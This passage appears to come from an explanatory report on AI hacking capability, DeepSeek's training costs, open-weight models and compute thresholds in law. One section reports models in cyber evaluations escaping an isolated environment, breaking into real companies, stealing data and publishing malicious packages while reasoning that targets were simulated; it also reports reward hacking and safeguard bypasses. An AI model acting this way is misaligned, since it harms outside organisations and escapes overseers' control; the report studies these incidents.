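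Even AISI, which tests models for hacking skills, has underestimated how fast those skills would grow. It measures the length of task that models can finish with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the projections. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Forecasts are unlikely to be more accurate for skills that nobody is testing.

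These results show that ability is growing, but they don't prove that size caused the growth. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, and the models that AISI compared may also differ in their training text, reinforcement learning and much else. GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence about size, because OpenAI trained otherwise similar models in several sizes and tested them all. Results also depend on the compute a model uses while running. On the 32-step attack, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's results by up to 59%, with no change in its size.

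### Real break-ins during tests

In 2026, models under test also attacked real organisations. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which the first search had missed.

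All four occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

| Claude model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
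| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems in January | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Took login details and several hundred rows of data from a company with the same name as the fictional target | Identified the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen login details to enter a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
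| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. To register an account, it tried and failed to find money for a phone number, and eventually found a free email service that worked.

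In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. It had largely believed the models' written statements that everything was simulated. By September it had reconsidered. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

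Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no sign that any of the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

These incidents closely fit one part of the Ganguli group's argument. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its intended limits. A mistake created those conditions and revealed the behaviour.

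Misconfigured networks don't explain every case. In August AISI reported an incident from tests in which it ran seven models on two simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Who is responsible

In *Don't Let "Models Out of Control" Become Companies' Excuse* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), Timnit Gebru objects to the way companies talk about events like the Hugging Face breach. She says OpenAI trained models to exploit flaws, tested whether they could, and failed to isolate the test properly. She thinks describing the breach as a super-powerful AI out of control advertises the product and distracts people from the company's poor security.

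Similarly, McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than the attacker, and that Anthropic's disclosure holds the same lessons.

Much of the evidence from Anthropic's incidents supports this view. The company and its partner left the machines online and didn't notice for months, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic security gaps, so the break-ins took persistence more than rare skill. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

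Gebru's explanation fits the Hugging Face breach less well. She says that proper isolation would have kept the models off the internet, but according to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI had isolated them and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Stronger isolation might have held, but the case shows that models become harder to contain as they get better at hacking, as people who worry about general capability would expect.

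Poor containment also can't explain why some models behave worse than others in the same conditions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But newer models are not always more restrained. AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper, without permission, with software that others would install.

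The company is still responsible when the model misbehaves, because it trained the model. A carmaker is likewise responsible for faulty brakes as well as for testing the car on a public road. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting both a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned". Gebru's demand for accountability is therefore compatible with the view that the models are dangerous, and it becomes more pressing as models become more capable.

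She also suspects the companies' motives. On 29 September President Trump and AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, which she calls a performance. She argues that frightening talk helps companies win the right to regulate themselves. She doubts the independence of METR, the organisation investigating Anthropic's incidents, because she says it shares funders and friends with the company. These are good reasons to want outside evidence. The Zero Energy results partly provide it, since a government body designed and ran the test, although it relied on OpenAI for early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

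Gebru is more worried about what models get wrong. Her interviewer described American press reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The crew were preparing to board it when an officer discovered the error. Gebru blames companies that oversell such systems and users who act on the output without checking it. The danger in that case came from people trusting a model's mistaken output, which a test of hacking ability would not have predicted.

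## DeepSeek and the falling cost of capability

The strongest hacking skills first appeared in models from a few companies with enormous budgets. How soon others can build such models depends on how fast the cost of a given ability falls. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, brought this question to public attention. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and said the computing used to train it had cost $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply.

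### How DeepSeek-V3 cut costs

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token. In most layers, DeepSeek divided the largest part of the network into 256 small networks, or experts. A router scores every expert for each token and activates eight of them, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Another expert processes every token to capture patterns that occur everywhere.

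Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually correct this by penalising uneven use during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different method. The router picks the eight experts with the highest values of

s + b

where s is the expert's score for the token and b is an adjustment. After each training step, the software lowers b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight each one's output gets.

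DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. A Transformer uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token (the "keys" and "values") to avoid calculating them again. In a long conversation these can fill a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one much shorter list of numbers for each token, plus a small record of its position, and reconstructs the keys and values when needed. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the low training cost.

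The third saving came from less precise arithmetic. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. A chip can in theory work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number can take at most 256 values. If one number in a group is unusually large, the software stretches the scale to fit it, and the small numbers lose most of their detail. DeepSeek gave each small group its own scale, so that an outlier affected only the numbers in its group, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training achieved.

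DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the training compute was

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about ten times GPT-3's. A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed eighteen times as much.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The price comes from a single multiplication:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

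A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and pretraining took less than two months. Outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of tokens it trained on. Still, the figures are consistent with one another, because they imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run.

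The technical report states that the price excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Heim and Huang point out in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that it also excludes staff, data and infrastructure. The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million at $40,000 each, which is what a similar chip, the H100, could cost.

The company had far more hardware than this one run required. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of several types. He puts their cost at around $1 billion, though he couldn't confirm the number. The $5.576 million is therefore a fair price for repeating the final run with the methods already worked out, but a newcomer with $6 million could not have produced V3.

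### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek turned V3's pretrained base model into a reasoning model. They first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any examples of human reasoning. It attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a program rewarded it for a correct final answer in the required format, regardless of how it had reached that answer.

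The model tries each question several times, and the training compares its attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a question and four are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all sixteen attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

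R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also suddenly started writing "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers started again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. The AIME score barely changed, reaching 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. So most of R1's mathematical ability came from rewarding correct answers, and the later stages mostly made it a better assistant.

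The same approach works less well where no program can check the answer. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that when another model scored answers for helpfulness, the model in training learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Its reward rose while its performance on complex reasoning fell.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of this training when the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. It had used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare fine-tuning data:

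512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, V3, so reinforcement learning added only about 5% to the cost.

### The market reaction

On Monday 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's assistant was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China’s DeepSeek impresses. But is a ‘fast follow’ good enough in AI?* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day, a loss in market value that Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts at $589 billion.

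Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer Nvidia chips than expected, though investors had learned almost nothing new about costs that day. DeepSeek had published V3's price a month earlier, and results from a preview of R1 had been public since November. Amodei suspects that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1.

### Whether the price was a surprise

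TIME's *Is DeepSeek Panic Overblown* reported that many analysts thought DeepSeek had undermined the American industry's core beliefs. If a small budget could produce a model close to the best, the giant budgets looked unnecessary. The *Nature* paper revived the argument, and ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's 2024 projection that building a model could eventually cost $100 billion. It concluded that DeepSeek had disproved the projection. But the $294,000 covered only the last stage of training, and Amodei was projecting the cost of future frontier models.

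Amodei argues that V3's price was about what anyone should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, through better methods and more efficient use of hardware. V3 came out roughly a year after American developers had trained comparable models, and he judges that it was worse than them by a factor of about two in compute. Its expected cost was therefore

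earlier cost ÷ (4 × 2) = one eighth of the earlier cost

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, a model on the trend would have cost $3.75 million, and if it means $50 million, $6.25 million. V3's training cost is between the two.

This calculation relies on a guess and an unpublished number from the head of a competing company, but a rough check is possible without either. Cottier's group estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, or perhaps twice that at rental prices. V3 came out 21 months later and cost between a seventh and a fourteenth as much. That implies costs fell between three- and fivefold a year, and V3 was also the better model. Its price was impressive, but it fits a trend that had been under way for years.

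Heim, a researcher at RAND, also thought the market had got it wrong. He and Huang distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The **access effect** is that more organisations can afford a given ability. The **performance effect** is that organisations with large computing clusters can use the gain to build more capable systems. If a method cuts the compute needed for an ability to a quarter, an ability that used to cost $40 million costs $10 million, and a company that still spends $40 million gets what would have cost $160 million.

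Both sides therefore accept that a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, but they disagree about what the richest companies will do with the savings. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares expected these companies to buy fewer chips, while Amodei expected them to spend as much or more on smarter models.

### What the companies did next

Amodei was right about spending. The four largest spenders have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

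Varoquaux and colleagues, who are critics of scale, had described a precedent. They recall that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current enthusiasm for deep learning, trained on a few graphics processors and outperformed systems trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. That could have made AI research affordable for everyone, but developers built models that needed far more graphics processors, an example of the Jevons effect. These critics and Amodei would have made much the same forecast about spending, although the critics consider the outcome wasteful.

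DeepSeek's later models are better evidence of whether high spending is necessary than the spending itself, since companies can all make the same mistake. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But DeepSeek has not taken the lead. V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, and it matched that model on AISI's short tasks but did worse on a longer simulated attack.

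The critics' reading still has some merit. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. A company that only aims to follow the leaders doesn't need the largest budget. How far this counts against the importance of scale depends partly on whether the followers could have made the same progress without the leaders.

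### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is one way to follow at low cost, and DeepSeek uses it openly with its own models. It used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and it published several small models trained on R1's answers. Guo and colleagues report that these small models did better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions.

Whether DeepSeek also trained on its rivals' outputs is more contentious. Scientific American reports that, in documents released with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on doing so. R1-Zero's training supports that claim for reasoning, because its AIME score rose fivefold when it was rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers. This doesn't settle the question for the base model, whose training text DeepSeek hasn't published. The web now contains a lot of chatbot-written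 text, so a developer that uses recent pages can train on some of a rival's output unintentionally.

If cheap models depend on distillation from expensive ones, their low price doesn't show that the expensive ones were unnecessary. Distillation also makes a technical lead harder to keep, because a company that sells access to its best model is also selling its competitors text they could train on.

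### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the original limits, but the government banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Heim and Huang say were about as good for DeepSeek's purposes as the chips American companies used.

Analysts disagreed about what this showed about export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes R1's release as "contrary to what export controls promised". Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND argued that the shortage of chips had pushed Chinese companies to make their models more efficient. Amodei rejects both views. He writes that DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than American companies, so the controls neither failed nor caused its innovations. He thinks their purpose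 is to keep China from getting the millions of chips that future models will need. Amodei supports the controls and has a commercial interest in them, since Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

Heim and Huang argue that export controls work slowly, because data centres built before the restrictions keep running. They also think controls are more likely to limit a whole industry than to stop a single training run, since AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve users and for other work with finished models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that learning less from the same data doubled the requirement again. He said his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

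Something like this happened to another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. American companies have also had trouble meeting sudden demand, so this episode can't show how much of the shortage the controls caused. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model on their own chips. Open release is partly a way around a shortage of compute, so it weakens the effect that Heim and Huang expected.

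### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = today's date − release date of that closed model

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, where the leading open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones.

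| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
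| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | Best available | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | Best available | 8–10 months |

Part of the variation comes from the skill being tested. A model can be close to the frontier on average but further behind in hacking, especially in long attacks that require planning and recovering from mistakes. The difference between public and private tests is more troubling, because developers can tune their models to public questions or train on the answers by accident, as happened with C4. If open-weight developers do this more than their rivals, public scores make the gap look smaller than it is.

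The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since, as it will until a better open-weight model appears. Barry's figure dates from before that release, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference between three months and six or seven.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability, because closed models improve in jumps. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Ergo, about three months further back, scored 323. Kimi therefore trails the leader by more than twice as many points as Ergo trails Kimi, although the two lags are similar in length. All these measures also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

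The gap between open and closed models hasn't narrowed steadily. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around R1's release. Amodei had predicted this, because in January 2025 companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning that several could afford to match the leader, and he expected that to change once spending rose. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In hacking, however, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

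### When a dangerous skill becomes cheap

For safety, how quickly a dangerous skill spreads matters more than who is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

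Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3's abilities. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out how to attack six releases of the Firefox browser with only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

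This is the access effect applied to a dangerous skill, and the leaders can't prevent it by staying ahead. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and keep copies that nobody can recall. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own systems, but they have to get the fixes to every user, while an attacker needs to find only one user who hasn't installed them.

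## Compute thresholds in law

Regulators can do little about a model with a dangerous skill once anyone can download it. Several governments have therefore tried to learn about the most capable models before or soon after release. They can't examine every model, and nobody knows which ones are dangerous until someone tests them, so most of these governments have selected models by the amount of computation used to train them.

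A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model. The developer estimates the compute, for example with the 6ND rule. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has extra duties, such as notifying the government, testing for dangerous skills and reporting accidents. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, training would cost about $170,000 at 10²³ FLOP, $17 million at 10²⁵ and $170 million at 10²⁶, so a company is unlikely to cross the higher thresholds without noticing.

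### The thresholds adopted so far

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models of biological sequences | None | Notify the government, report on security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Produces language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
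| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and attack | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
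| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies training models above it had to give the government information, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not give the government power to block a release. Its threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because such a model could help someone design a dangerous virus even if it were much smaller than a chatbot. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. His June 2026 order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access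 to models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

The EU uses two compute thresholds, one of which helps identify general-purpose models. The AI Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can do, which is hard for a developer to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data (about 17 trillion tokens by the 6ND rule). The threshold is only a guide. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only that one job, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it falls below the threshold.

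The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. A developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

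California's SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53 as the first state law to impose transparency and reporting duties on large generative AI platforms. Companies must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

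Legislators narrowed SB 53 to reduce opposition. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom reopened the question of audits in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks by 16 November.

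Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, the following March, an amended version that closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since become the third state to enact a law on frontier models, by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law requires outside evaluation.

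Congress could still override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal to do so. The Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

### Which models the numbers cover

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

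C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Leaving aside when each model came out, the thresholds sort it and three others as follows.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose mark (10²³) | EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | US state laws (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
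| Grok 4 | More than 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added little. R1, which set off the market panic of January 2025, was therefore well below every threshold meant for dangerous models. The European Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

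CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because the leading developers rarely publish what outsiders need to estimate compute. The legal duties apply even when outsiders can't make an estimate, since developers know their own figures.

### The case for counting compute

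In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these rules. They accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, but argue that regulators need something they can measure easily and early, and that nothing else meets this need as well.

Compute is easy to calculate from the hardware as well as from the model. An Nvidia A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, so it can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 20,000 such chips about six months at full speed, and real training runs are slower. A cloud company could check a customer's figure from its own records without seeing the model or the training text.

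A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which needs less scrutiny. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies.

The scaling laws link compute to capability. Mertens found that compute explained most of the differences in performance at the frontier, which supports the link for the models regulators are mainly concerned with.

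Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold should get closer study, and the results should determine what precautions it needs. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. This defence of thresholds holds only if the duties they trigger stay light. It would not justify banning a model, or permanently requiring expensive safeguards, just because its compute was high.

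### Hooker's objections

Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. None of the governments that chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ had explained why the number shouldn't be higher or lower. When she wrote in 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold, and only a handful would have met the European one. Models far below both thresholds were already producing toxic text and leaking private details from their training data. She concludes that the thresholds were a precaution against future risks, and that governments should have specified which risks.

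Her point about deployed models is out of date. The first models on Epoch AI's list came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order that would have covered them. A rule meant to give early warning should also apply to few models at first. The lack of a reason for the exact number is a more serious problem, although lawmakers often have to draw a line on a continuous scale, as they do with speed limits.

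Hooker's strongest argument is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model as capable as one that once needed T needs only

T ÷ gᵗ

At Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 for g, three years of progress reduce the compute needed from 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10²⁴. By late 2026, a developer could have used half the compute of the EU's threshold to match the models that Biden's order was written for. Estimates of g vary widely, but all of them imply that a fixed threshold covers a falling share of the models with any given skill.

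Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They are meant as a filter, which doesn't require predicting which skill appears at which size, only that models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than those below it. This answers her complaint that researchers are bad at forecasting abilities, but it doesn't solve the problem of drift. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators will have to update the thresholds.

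It is hard to know whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since smaller runs can produce the same skills. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since companies with less money will cross it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, cites a projection that the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A single threshold can't both track a fixed level of danger and exempt all but the richest companies, because the two aims require it to move in opposite directions.

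### What the count leaves out

Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the EU's also includes the compute used to generate artificial training text.

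Counting all training compute toward a threshold is now the better choice, since developers rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. But even the full count doesn't reliably track capability, as DeepSeek showed by improving a model with reinforcement learning that used little compute.

Other companies can also train a finished model further. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, but a company could remove the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

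Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability without repeating its training. Suppose a large model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes about 6 × 10²², for a total of 2.6 × 10²³. Even if the compute used to generate the text counts under the law, the small model is nearly forty times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, because the total excludes the compute used to train the large model.

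The count also excludes compute used after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Its training compute almost certainly fell below 10²⁶. A user can improve such a model's results without changing its training compute, either by letting it work for longer, as AISI found with its simulated attacks, or by running many copies together.

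Even the training figure depends on choices that lawmakers haven't all made. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice if a run fails and has to restart, or count a failed experiment at all. If a model keeps learning after release, all its use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

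### Harm from small systems

Another objection is that some of the best-documented harms have come from systems that no plausible threshold would cover. From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and showed in 2023 that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. The model was a set of decision trees, and even a threshold a million times lower than the EU's 10²⁵ floating-point operations would not have covered it.

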